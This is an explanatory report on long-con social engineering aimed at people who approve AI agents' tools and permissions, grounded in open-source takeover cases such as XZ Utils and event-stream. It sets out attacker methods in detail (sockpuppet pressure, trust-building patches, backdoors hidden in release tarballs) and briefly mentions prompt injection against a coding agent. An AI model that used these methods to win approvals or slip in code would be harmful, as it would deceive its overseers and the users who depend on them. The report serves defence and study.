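# Long-con social engineering against the people who authorize AI agents

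## The people who authorize AI agents, and what a long con is

Social engineering means getting into a system by deceiving the people who can grant access to it. In a long con, the attacker builds a relationship or a reputation well before asking for what they want. The target is a gatekeeper, a person whose approval lets code, a contributor, a transaction or an AI agent act with authority. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Each of those actions depends on approval that someone gave earlier, so the spread of agents has made more people worth targeting.

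Suppose a team uses an agent to sort its customer email and draft replies. The developer in charge hears from a contributor to an open-source project that the team relies on. The two have traded bug reports for a year, and the contributor has always been helpful. The contributor now maintains a small tool that would let the agent send replies as well, and asks if the developer would like to try it. The developer skims the description on the install screen, recognises the name and turns the tool on for the whole team, so every reply to a customer now passes through the contributor's code.

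The developer judged a person and hardly looked at the software. That is usually sensible, since nobody has time to read all the code they run, but a long con exploits the habit.

### Who can say yes

In a small team, one person might do every job described here. In a larger team, different people do them, and a single approval covers much more in some jobs than in others.

The most visible gatekeeper is the user who answers approval prompts, the requests from an agent to allow or refuse a particular action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A user who tires of these prompts can grant a standing permission, which covers later actions without a new request. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, and recent versions start interactive sessions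 in this mode by default. Many users therefore no longer approve each step, and they make many of their decisions beforehand, when they choose the mode and the tools.

Users can also forget standing permissions that are still in force. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one of them, Claude Cowork, they found no way to revoke access to a folder within the app. Permissions didn't carry over to new sessions, but old sessions kept theirs when reopened.

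The developer installs the agent's tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) treats tools as arbitrary code execution and requires an application to get the user's explicit consent before invoking one. It also says developers should treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The *Specification* acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these rules and leaves that to whoever builds the application. An attacker running a long con works to get their server trusted so that the exception applies to it.

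A single install can cover many people. When a developer selects a Claude Code plugin (a bundle of tools and instructions), they see a pane that can list what it will add, though for plugins from outside Anthropic's official catalogue the list may be missing until installation. The developer can then choose project scope, which enables the plugin for everyone who works in the repository, once each of them has run an install command. Later versions matter as much as the first. Plugins from most official catalogues update automatically by default, while those from third parties do not. If the tool in the scene were a third-party plugin, a contributor could slip in a bad version later only if someone on the team fetched the update or had turned on automatic updates.

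Criminals already use this route. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reported that researchers at the security firm ESET had found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Partly because of social engineering, contributors to Model Context Protocol have proposed that applications show the full command and ask for consent before a one-click install runs anything. That would expose a hidden command, but it would do much less to stop one that the developer reads and approves because a friend sent it.

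Open-source maintainers are less visible. They decide which changes enter a project and who can publish its releases. Agents run on a lot of open-source software. If a maintainer accepts a malicious change, everyone who installs the next release gets it without seeing an approval prompt that warns them. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust.

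An administrator grants agents their accounts and access to data. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a system that gives agents their own identities, a user can let an agent read that user's own mail, but only an administrator can grant permissions across the whole organization. The administrator can also set permissions once on a blueprint, and every agent identity created from it inherits them. Microsoft blocks some powers entirely. Even a deceived administrator, for example, cannot give an agent full control of all user accounts. Microsoft's *Grant tenant-wide admin consent to applications* warns that consenting to any application gives the organization's data to the app's publisher as well as to the app.

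Moving money may require a co-signer. Organizations that hold cryptocurrency often use threshold approval, which requires at least k of n people to approve a transaction and is written k-of-n. In the accounts that Safe Foundation documents, the owners can set the threshold anywhere from one to the total number of owners, and adding or removing an owner requires a transaction that itself meets the threshold. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker must obtain three approvals, which is harder than obtaining one unless all the owners rely on the same person to tell them what they are signing.

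### How open-source projects hand out authority

Anyone can send an open-source project a patch, a file of proposed changes for someone else to apply. On sites such as GitHub, people usually do this through a pull request, which a maintainer can accept (merge) or refuse. A merged pull request gives its author no new powers, but it does leave a public record. Git, the software most projects use to track changes, records both the author of a change and the committer who put it into the main code.

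Tan, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?*, assumed that developers gained commit access, the right to change a project's code without asking anyone else, when their names first appeared in the committer field. For Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, they could check 62 such cases against the project's own list of collaborators, and they confirmed 57.

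Larger projects put ranks between a contributor's first merged change and commit access. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, a newcomer first becomes a member. Under its *Roles and responsibilities*, the newcomer finds sponsors, the sponsors vote for the membership request, and an administrator adds the newcomer to the organization. The next rank is reviewer. At Gardener, a related project, a reviewer must serve at least three months and have the backing of a quorum of existing approvers before becoming an approver.

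At the Apache Software Foundation (ASF), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, each project's management committee invites people to become committers. As the foundation explains in *The ASF contributor ladder*, projects differ on what a committer may then do. Some let committers change the code before anyone reviews it. Others require a colleague's approval first, so commit access does not always let someone change the code alone. The management committee ranks above the committers and decides when to start work on a release. The right to publish that release matters most to an attacker, because users install releases and few compare them with the public code.

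Tan and colleagues looked at 734 popular projects and found written rules for gaining commit access in only 43. In the typical project, under 2% of outside developers ever got commit access. That figure is a poor guide to the chances of someone who seeks it, because it covers everyone who contributed anything, and most of them probably never wanted it.

The written rules for becoming a maintainer mostly test skill and stamina. One project asks applicants to list five non-trivial pull requests that it accepted without modification. Another wants a record of medium to large pull requests over the past six months, and a third expects maintainers to give more than a quarter of their time. Some projects favour employees of companies that have contributed before. An attacker with a salary and a patient employer can meet these requirements by doing the same good work as an honest volunteer, and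 the project has no obvious way to tell the two apart.

The advice in the Apache Software Foundation's *Becoming a committer* assumes that the newcomer is "acting in good faith", and its disclaimer adds that individuals on the committee make the decision for their own reasons.

*A grounded theory of Community Package Maintenance Organizations* (2021) concerns volunteer groups that take over the upkeep of software packages. These groups often have a trust-building process before they give anyone write access to the code, but the study's preliminary observations suggest that they often skip it when they recruit a maintainer for a package they are adopting. An attacker may therefore have much less to prove when a package badly needs a maintainer.

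### How a long con differs from other attacks

The standard example of a long con is the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression library. The attackers spent years gaining the maintainer's trust before they introduced a backdoor (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026, *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*).

In mass phishing, the attacker sends the same false notice, such as a warning that a mailbox is about to close, to a hundred thousand strangers and waits for a few to click. Unlike in a long con, the attacker puts no effort into any particular recipient, so they lose nothing if one ignores the notice.

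In credential theft, the attacker obtains a password, or something that works like one, and acts as the victim. The security guidance from Model Context Protocol (2025) describes an attack that doesn't require anyone to trust the attacker, who diverts an authorization code, exchanges it for access tokens without the user's explicit approval, and then uses an outside service as that user.

Prompt injection targets the AI agent. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covered a demonstration in which 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, used a clean-looking code repository to expose Claude Code to this kind of attack. The developer may have had no opinion of whoever wrote the repository.

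Attackers mix these methods. A long con can end in a stolen password, and a trusted contributor can plant a prompt injection. An attack is a long con if the gatekeeper says yes largely because of a history that the attacker built for that purpose.

The nearest real parallel to the scene with the email tool is a doubtful case by that test. In September 2025, the security vendor Koi Security disclosed that postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email through the Postmark service, was secretly copying users' messages to an outside address. SC Media reported that the publisher had uploaded 15 versions without the malicious code before adding it. Koi described a publisher with a real reputation and a tool that developers were recommending to their teams, which sounds very much like a long con.

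The dates are evidence against calling the postmark-mcp case a long con. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If that is right, the publisher released all the clean versions within about two days. Koi also found that the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's own repository and released it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, which required no standing in the real project. Much of users' trust in the package seems to have come from Postmark's reputation, so impersonation explains the case better than a patient effort to build trust. It would count as a long con only if the publisher had built a personal reputation with the attack in mind. Koi's guesses at a motive include money trouble, which suggests a developer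 who turned malicious later.

The difference matters for defence because most agent permission systems address other threats. In the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, the usual adversary is an agent that misbehaves because of prompt injection or its own errors, and six of the systems guard against hostile third-party tools. Their classification of adversaries does not include a person who persuades the user to grant permission.

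### Why the evidence comes from open source

An attacker who wants to become a maintainer has to do much of the work in public. Apache's committees, for example, are supposed to hold most of their conversations on open mailing lists, and a project's code history records each accepted change with a name and a date. Investigators can read the messages in order years later. When an impostor courts a company through private chats and video calls, the company holds the records and has little reason to publish them.

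The public record is still incomplete. Apache's committees discuss new committers on a private list, so outsiders can see how a candidate behaved and whether they were promoted, but not the committee's discussion. The record also omits attempts that nobody noticed, and there is no good way to estimate how many there have been.

An open record also doesn't mean that anyone was reading it at the time. Hamer and colleagues summarised a meeting of 12 participants from six US government agencies. Some participants said that buyers of commercial software know who the vendor is but can't see how the vendor works, whereas open source work is visible but the person behind it may be unknown. One participant thought that in practice nobody was reviewing the code.

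Applying this evidence to AI agents is partly an argument by analogy. The analogy is close for a developer who installs tools, who, like a maintainer, may have known the other party for a year and may be approving code that many people will run. It is weakest for approval prompts, because an agent's user may judge a request in seconds with no person in view, whereas a maintainer judges a person over months. Michael and Roesner note from earlier research that users often grant too much permission when prompts overwhelm them, which can happen without anyone first winning their trust. A long con could still reach such a user indirectly. The attacker's reputation might get a tool installed, and the user might then approve a request weeks later because they recognise the tool's name in the prompt.

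## How an attacker became a maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on nearly every Linux system. In 2021 Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it alone and without pay. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) puts the number of active members in the project's chat channel at around ten. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code without asking anyone, and in February 2024 they published a release with a backdoor.

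### Harmless patches and private help

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) reconstructed the campaign, largely from public emails and the code history. Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a small settings file for text editors. A second patch a month later fixed an apparent build problem. Cox saw nothing wrong with these early patches, even in retrospect. On 7 February 2022, Collin merged the first change that listed Jia Tan's email address as the author.

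The patches took little effort, and they gave Jia Tan a public record in the project. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, and Przymus and Durieux thought the reviews were reasonable even when the code was fairly complicated. Collin told the mailing list in May 2022 that Jia Tan had been helping him off-list, and those messages have never become public.

Collin had no particular reason to investigate someone who sent him editor settings, and if he had, he would have found a fairly ordinary developer. According to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, the GitHub account dated from January 2021, and its owner wrote more than 500 patches for several projects from early 2022 onwards. Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, citing press reports, describes a 2021 change by the same account to libarchive, a library for handling archive files, that replaced a function with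 a less secure one. That change looks bad now, but nobody noticed at the time, so a background check would have helped Collin only if he had spotted something that libarchive's own developers had missed.

### The complaints

On 22 April 2022 a newcomer to the mailing list, "Jigar Kumar", complained that one of Jia Tan's patches had still not been accepted and that patches sat on the list for years. By then Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches.

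A second newcomer, "Dennis Ens", politely asked on 19 May whether anyone still maintained XZ for Java, a sister project. Collin apologised the same day for being slow. He said that he had too little time, that something would have to change, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

On 7 June Kumar wrote that nothing would happen until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and he reminded the list that the project was an unpaid hobby. A week later Kumar accused him of choking the project. On 21 June Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health, told him that "the community desires more" and suggested that he hand over one of the two projects. The next day Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan why they couldn't commit the patch themselves.

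Collin answered on 29 June. Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already", he wrote, and a change in maintainership was under way.

The complaints made a slow hobby project look like a public failure that needed a new maintainer, and Jia Tan was the only visible candidate. Mensching (2024), in *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects*, points out that the people complaining never offered to do any work, which left the attacker as the only one helping. Jia Tan did not have to ask for authority on the mailing list, because two apparent strangers were asking on their behalf.

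Collin told the list that he had been thinking about a co-maintainer for a long time, but that it was hard to find someone with the skill, the time and a lasting interest. He also raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan nearly three weeks before Kumar called for a new maintainer. The complaints probably hurried a decision he was already considering, and he might well have promoted Jia Tan later without them.

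Collin had some reason to suspect the complainers. He could see that they were new and contributed no code, and he knew that Kumar's first complaint was unfair. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* later reported another clue. Among the accounts that appeared during the campaign, those using Proton Mail had encryption keys created on the day of their first post or a few days before. Users can replace their keys, however, so a new key doesn't prove that an account is new. The complainers' rudeness wasn't much of a clue either. Mensching, who writes about maintainers' burnout from experience, presents the thread as a typical exchange between a maintainer and the people who use his software for free.

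### From helper to maintainer

Jia Tan's authority grew in small steps over the following months. In September 2022 they told the mailing list what the next big release would contain. Collin added them to the project's GitHub organization on 28 October, which gave them no special access. On 30 November he replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that reached both him and Jia Tan, and the project's documentation began to name Jia Tan as a maintainer. On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly. This was the first firm proof that they had commit access, and it came 14 months after they submitted the editor settings.

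In exchange, Collin got someone to do the chores. Each step looked like ordinary delegation, and because he ran the project alone, nobody else had to agree to it. A candidate at Kubernetes would have needed sponsors, and a candidate at Apache would have needed a committee's backing.

Sources disagree about when Jia Tan became able to publish releases. Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to December 2022, while Cox says it was version 5.4.2, released on 18 March 2023. According to Collin's review notes, published by Tukaani, the home of XZ Utils, Jia Tan signed the 5.4.2 label in the code history, but Collin still built and signed the tarball, the packaged file that Linux distributions download. Jia Tan made the tarballs from 5.4.3 onwards. Control of the tarballs was more valuable than signing the label because a tarball can contain things that are missing from the public code,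 and the backdoor later depended on this.

Jia Tan also took over channels through which outsiders might have raised an alarm. In March 2023 they redirected bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software, to themselves. In January 2024 they moved the project's website to GitHub, where they could control it. But Collin, under his GitHub name Larhzu, says in *xz backdoor* that only he ever had access to the main Tukaani website and the code repositories there. After the discovery, he could move the projects back to that site.

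On 22 June 2023 another newcomer, "Hans Jansen", submitted patches that let the library choose the fastest version of a function as it starts up. Collin merged the first patches and reworked the last one before Jia Tan merged it. Two weeks after the submission, Jia Tan switched the feature off in the OSS-Fuzz tests. The backdoor later got in through this feature. Cox thinks each change could have been innocent on its own, and a small speed gain was a good reason to accept the first.

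Collin was a careful maintainer. According to his notes, he fixed a memory leak in one of Jia Tan's tests, reverted a change he disliked and cleaned up needlessly complicated code. He also wrote that he found some additions to the library useless, but Jia Tan kept insisting and he eventually accepted them. The additions had no technical faults, so he was conceding a matter of taste, as maintainers often do with colleagues they want to keep.

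Collin came closest to catching the later attack with version 5.4.5, when he noticed odd file-ownership data in Jia Tan's tarball before the release became official and asked about it. The simplest explanation was that Jia Tan had run the wrong command, but they would not admit it, even though that would have ended the questions. Collin built his own tarball, compared the two, found no other differences and let the release go out. The same comparison might have exposed the attack in version 5.6.0. But developers routinely add the kind of file that was altered when they package a release, so he could have attributed the difference to a different version of the tools.

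### What the attacker's work consisted of

Przymus and Durieux tried to measure the campaign as a whole. They collected 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the code), 307 mailing-list messages and 2,944 events from GitHub. They labelled more than 91,000 changed lines by type and examined the commits, emails and reviews by hand. Only eight commits contained malicious code, all from 2024.

In 2022 Jia Tan mainly wrote code. In 2023 they did most of the maintenance, handling releases, announcements, users' questions and the build system, and in early 2024 they went back to coding. Most of the lines they changed were in documentation and translations. Przymus and Durieux regard such work as a low-risk way to build credibility, since few people examine it closely. Przymus and Durieux also suspect that Jia Tan produced the translations with automatic tools or copied them from other projects, mainly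 because no one is likely to know so many languages.

The finding on translation calls for caution. Collin checked the translation files separately and found them in order. Where they differed from the volunteer translators' versions, he could explain the difference, which was usually a fix to spacing. Translation files are also long, and software updates them automatically during packaging, so a count of changed lines probably overstates the amount of work involved.

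There is better evidence for the broader point that contributors can earn credit with little effort. Jia Tan used a grammar checker and fixed compiler warnings, and Collin recalls that Jia Tan liked to run a spell-checker over the code. Each small fix added to Jia Tan's record. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person who ran it, and they expect language models to make believable contributions even easier to produce.

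The project also seemed to be getting healthier, so judged by results, Jia Tan's promotion would have looked like a success in early 2023. During the months when Jia Tan was gaining trust in 2022, eight new people joined the 29 who had been active on the mailing list, and six of the eight were active only in that period. Collin's commits thanked contributors 65 times, compared with a median of 16 in earlier years. Przymus and Durieux suspect some accounts of being puppets but found no direct links between them, and some of the newcomers may well have been real users who noticed that development had picked up.

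Przymus and Durieux want tools that flag unusual patterns of contribution. They concede that, even in hindsight, Jia Tan's record is hard to distinguish from that of a keen and capable volunteer.

### The release and the Linux distributions

Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, the first with the backdoor, on 24 February 2024. The backdoor was in a compression library that some Linux systems load into OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins. On those systems, it let anyone with a particular private key run commands without logging in. Most of the backdoor was disguised as test data, and the step that activated it was only in the release tarball.

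The release was useful to the attacker only if people installed it. Most people get XZ Utils from a Linux distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, which packages thousands of programs into an operating system. The attacker therefore also had to get the release past the distributions' packagers, who saw Jia Tan as the established maintainer of a project they already relied on.

Several of them needed no persuading. Within two days, Debian added 5.6.0 to its unstable branch, where it tries out new versions. On 29 February, Nader (2024) asked Ubuntu to take it as well, in *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental*, because it decompressed files 60% faster in his tests on ordinary PC processors. Nothing suggests that he was part of the plot. The release would have attracted honest supporters anyway, because it contained real improvements, including some Jia Tan had written at Collin's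 request.

Jia Tan wrote directly to Fedora's packager. Jones (2024), of the software company Red Hat, remembers Jia Tan as "very insistent" that Fedora should update. When another poster on Fedora's mailing list remarked that the culprit had pressed distributions to adopt the release, Jones replied that this was not unusual. He had sent such messages about his own software, and he said packagers usually welcome an enthusiastic maintainer. He also thought the malicious code was so well hidden that days of reading the tarball would probably have turned up nothing.

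By early March, Fedora had noticed that Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors in programs, was finding errors in the new version. Jones's team followed normal practice and reported them to the maintainer, Jia Tan, who was the attacker and was trusted to explain them. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a fix that Cox calls a misdirection. The next day they quietly replaced the test files that contained the backdoor, said the new ones would be easier to reproduce, and released version 5.6.1.

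Fedora escaped partly by accident. While waiting for the fix, its packagers had switched off the feature that Hans Jansen contributed, which also disabled the backdoor. Fedora 40 was about to enter beta and stayed on the patched 5.6.0. The development version that would become Fedora 41 took 5.6.1.

On 25 March Hans Jansen returned after nine months and asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. Within about a day, two accounts that nobody had seen before wrote in support, and both mentioned the Valgrind errors. Thorsten Glaser, a Debian developer, objected that only the package's official maintainer should bring in a whole new version, and asked whether that maintainer was all right. One of the new accounts replied that people should stop debating policy, that the maintainer had uploaded nothing for five years, and that Fedora had fixed the problem weeks earlier.

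That reply used the same method as in 2022, giving a neglected package and a tired maintainer as the reason to hurry. It also used Fedora's decision to argue that Debian should follow, although Fedora had relied on Jia Tan's word about the errors. Debian's *stable changelog* records that Sebastian Andrzej Siewior imported 5.6.1 on 27 March, closing Jansen's request, and took over the package. It is unclear whether the pressure achieved much, since Siewior had already packaged 5.6.0 in February and might have taken the next version anyway.

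On 28 March, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to follow Debian in adopting XZ Utils 5.6.1, but Ubuntu never granted the request. In the request, preserved on Launchpad as *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, Jia Tan opens with a friendly greeting as "one of the upstream maintainers" and describes the release as a bug fix.

There are two explanations for the attacker's rush, and both could be true. Cox cites speculation that the attacker knew a change was coming to systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, and sped up. On 29 February a developer had proposed that systemd stop loading the compression library, which would apparently have defeated the attack, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Developers had already discussed it in late January. Przymus and Durieux point instead to the new versions of Red Hat's commercial system and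 of Debian that were due.

### How Andres Freund found the backdoor

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed a few odd symptoms over several weeks of running Debian's unstable branch. His disclosure, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), reported that remote logins were using too much processor time and that Valgrind was producing errors. A failed login that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took 0.8.

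Freund traced the delay to the compression library and at first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, but then he found the same code in the official release. He couldn't safely report the problem to the project because one of its maintainers appeared to be responsible, so on 28 March he reported it to Debian and to a private mailing list for Linux distributions. Debian went back to an older version that day. Freund published his findings on 29 March, almost five weeks after the release of version 5.6.0.

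By then the backdoor had reached mostly test and pre-release systems, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. Freund had not suspected Jia Tan of anything. He said he was not a security researcher, and he followed up a delay that most people would have ignored. According to Versolexis' *the internet was weeks away from disaster and no one knew*, an automatic transcript of a documentary, Freund thinks he would probably have missed the backdoor if its makers had put less effort into hiding it. The extra concealment used processor time, and he noticed the slowdown.

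Because the code was open, Freund could trace the problem from his own machine to a specific line in the tarball and see that the line was missing from the public source. That mismatch also led some distributions to soon switch to building XZ Utils from the public source.

Collin had to review everything Jia Tan had done since 2022, which took longer than finding the backdoor. He published the finished review on 29 May, the day he released clean versions of XZ Utils. He judged the great majority of the changes fine and kept them.

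### Who was behind the names

The Jia Tan account made the malicious changes and signed both bad releases. Jones was sure from the start that the backdoor was deliberate, but on the day of the disclosure he couldn't say whether someone had stolen the account or this was a long con. Freund thought theft was less likely because the account's owner had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes with other developers.

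Securelist sets out three possibilities for who was behind the attack. A small team may have run the campaign, or one person may have run all the identities. The third possibility is that Jia Tan was a real contributor who earned the position honestly and came under someone else's control in early 2024, while Kumar and Ens were just rude users who happened to turn up at the right time. If so, the XZ Utils attack would not be a long con, because nobody would have built Jia Tan's reputation in order to carry it out.

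That third version has a little support, because Jia Tan made the malicious commits outside their usual working hours. But a rushed attacker would leave the same pattern, and so would a team in which someone else made those commits. The rest of the evidence fits a planned campaign better. No real person called Jia Tan has come forward to say that somebody used them. In 2023, well before the supposed takeover, Hans Jansen supplied the feature that the backdoor needed, and later came back to promote the backdoored release.

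Kumar and Ens were very likely sockpuppets, false identities run by the attacker, but this is unproven. Cox reports that many of the addresses in the campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked data, which would be strange for addresses in normal use. Securelist adds that the addresses follow a similar pattern and that the messages contain similar spelling and grammar mistakes. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the accounts matched a familiar kind of manipulation but could still be a coincidence.

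The case for a state sponsor is weaker. It rests mostly on the attacker's patience. An expert in the documentary argued that criminals would not work for more than two years without a return. This argument about motive is plausible, but nobody has published anything that ties the campaign to a government.

Time zones have proved a poor guide to who Jia Tan was. Most of his commits carry the time zone of China and Singapore, but a few carry one used in eastern Europe and Israel, which led to speculation about Russian intelligence. Finland is also in that zone. Collin explains that Jia Tan recorded one of the suspected commits under Collin's name, with his agreement, because Collin had written much of it. He adds that routine use of the software can also alter such records. In an exchange with Bachmeyer (2024), *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, another developer withdrew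 part of his own analysis of the timestamps after Bachmeyer's script revealed a mistake in it.

The most useful missing evidence is probably the private correspondence between Collin and Jia Tan, in which Jia Tan must have gained much of Collin's trust. Collin has been writing an article about how the backdoor got into the releases, but his website still listed it as unfinished in August 2026.

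## Other attempts to take over open-source projects

The XZ Utils attacker spent more than two years on one project, but other people have tried to take over open-source projects or get changes accepted in much less time. In 2018 a stranger offered to maintain event-stream, a JavaScript package, and its author handed it over. In 2020 a newcomer and several other accounts pressed F-Droid, an app store for Android phones, to accept a change to its search. That year, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to test whether reviewers would catch them. In 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, disclosed a series of emails from people who wanted to become maintainers.

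| | event-stream | F-Droid | Linux kernel | OpenJS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent building trust | A month at most before the handover | Months of argument over one change, with no known earlier work | Apparently none; all five emails fall within 17 days | Little earlier involvement; no dates published |
| Request | Publishing rights | Acceptance of new search code | Acceptance of flawed patches | Maintainer status |
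| Who decided | The author, alone | The project's maintainers | Kernel reviewers and maintainers | The foundation |
| Evidence at the time | A friendly email offering a few hours a week | The code and a long discussion thread | The patches and two unfamiliar names | Similar emails under different names, with no details of any flaw |
| Outcome | Malicious code shipped in a Bitcoin wallet | A maintainer found a security flaw, and the project never merged the code | No deliberately flawed code reached the main kernel | No access granted |

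### event-stream: a voluntary handover

In 2011, Dominic Tarr released event-stream, a package that helps programs handle streams of data. Within about a year he had moved on to other designs. The package became popular only later, when a widely used build tool included it in its examples. By 2018 it had around two million downloads a week, and Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) counted 3,931 other packages that depended on it. Tarr owned 422 packages, earned nothing from event-stream and no longer used it.

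Tarr then handed the module to a GitHub user called right9ctrl, letting him change the code and publish new versions on the npm registry. In a comment reproduced in *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018), Tarr explained that "he emailed me and said he wanted to maintain the module". In Changelog's *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, Tarr recalled that right9ctrl had offered a few hours a week and was the first person ever to offer help.

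*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) places the approach between 5 August and 4 September 2018. On 5 August somebody published a small, harmless package called flatmap-stream, and right9ctrl proposed adding it to event-stream. A user had asked about such a feature in 2015, and Tarr had replied that he would welcome it. Arvanitis and colleagues presume that the attacker found this conversation. If so, a little research partly made up for the stranger's lack of a track record, because he or she was offering something Tarr had already agreed to.

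The harmless contributions came after the handover. In early September right9ctrl updated some dependencies, added examples and published a routine release. Arvanitis and colleagues suggest that the aim was to gain Tarr's trust, although right9ctrl already had all the access the attack needed. Some weeks after the handover, Tarr gave up about 340 old packages in bulk, for the sake of his mental health. Where a package already had another publisher, he removed himself. Because the routine work made event-stream seem to have an active maintainer, he gave up his access to it too, and could no longer undo anything right9ctrl did.

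On 9 September right9ctrl made event-stream depend on flatmap-stream, and on 5 October a new version of flatmap-stream appeared containing malicious code. Many projects installed that version through automatic updates. The code did nothing on most machines. It targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet whose developers used event-stream indirectly, and was designed to steal the keys of users with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

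npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reported that Copay had confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 of its software contained the malicious code. Copay had at first said that no affected version had reached the public, and Tarr believed that the attack had failed completely. Arvanitis and colleagues write that the attack directly affected several users. npm removed the malicious package on 26 November, about seven weeks after its release.

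The handover was hardly a long con, because Tarr had no history with right9ctrl. He agreed because he wanted to be rid of the package and somebody was willing to take it. He wrote in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018) that Node.js developers had long shared publishing rights with contributors, which "worked really well before bitcoin got popular". He told Changelog that he might have refused if asked a month later, because by then he was abandoning his old packages instead of giving them away.

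Many developers blamed Tarr for trusting a stranger, but he had no obvious way to vet right9ctrl. Others thought that people should check the code they run. The programmer Gary Bernhardt, quoted in *Popular NPM Package Compromised*, called this impossible, since a new project made with one common tool came with around a thousand dependencies. The thousands of projects that relied on event-stream had no say in who took it over. Tarr thought the people who depended on the code for their jobs should have been maintaining it, since they were the ones who would suffer if something went wrong.

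### F-Droid: pressure to merge

The newcomer at F-Droid wanted one change accepted and did not ask for lasting authority. According to 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability*, a previously unknown contributor proposed an often-requested improvement to the app's search, then spent months pressing the developers to merge it. Others joined in, and one argued that the code only had to be better than the existing search and that new contributors would drift away if the project never accepted their work.

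Hans-Christoph Steiner, a longtime F-Droid developer, would not hurry. He replied that search had always been bad, so there was no sudden crisis, and that a mistake could break the app for tens of thousands of people. Privately, he was also cautious because the change affected how the app built its database queries, an area where he knew he was weak, and the author of the original code had left. He later said he had been terrified of merging such a change without properly checking it (Risky Biz News, *F-Droid narrowly avoided XZ-like incident in 2020*, 2024). When he checked it, he found that the new code allowed SQL injection, a flaw that lets text typed into a search box run as a command to the database.

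Steiner told the story publicly in April 2024, after the XZ Utils disclosure, and called it a "similar kind of attempt", though it may not have been an attempt at all. At the time he asked whether he was just being paranoid. His later suspicion rested on the pressure from new accounts and on the contributor's decision to delete their account. 404 Media reported that the contributor did so when the maintainers tried to review the code, while Risky Biz News reported that it happened after they had found the flaw. Either would look suspicious on its own, but the contributor had already announced that they were tired of the project and were not coming back, and people who leave angry sometimes delete their accounts.

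There is a good case that the flaw was an honest mistake. Beginners often forget to guard against SQL injection, and at least some of the people asking for the merge seem to have been real developers with work elsewhere. Ordinary users wanted the change too. One, in the forum thread *Sort by title first in F-Droid client*, hoped it would not "get moldy because it is not the perfect solution". A later merge request, *overhaul the search based on two recent merge requests*, turned the closed proposal into a new search mode, so the idea had merit. The flaw would also have been an odd one to plant, because the search runs on the user's own phone and an attacker would still have needed a way to feed text into it.

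A frustrated newcomer therefore seems somewhat more likely than an attacker. Steiner's decision to refuse the code was sound either way, because he could judge the code without knowing who had sent it or why.

### The Linux kernel: a test of review

Linux kernel developers receive patches by email, often from people they have never met. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers used this to run an experiment on "hypocrite commits", their term for changes they knew to be flawed. Machek (2021), in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, quotes a timeline from the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board that lists five emails between 4 and 21 August. The researchers sent them under false identities from two Gmail addresses.

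At least one reviewer treated the false contributor as a beginner and wasted time trying to mentor them, according to a commenter under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) who was recalling the board's report. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the board found none of the deliberately flawed code in the main kernel.

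This is mildly reassuring about how kernel reviewers handle strangers, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a bad patch from a long-standing contributor.

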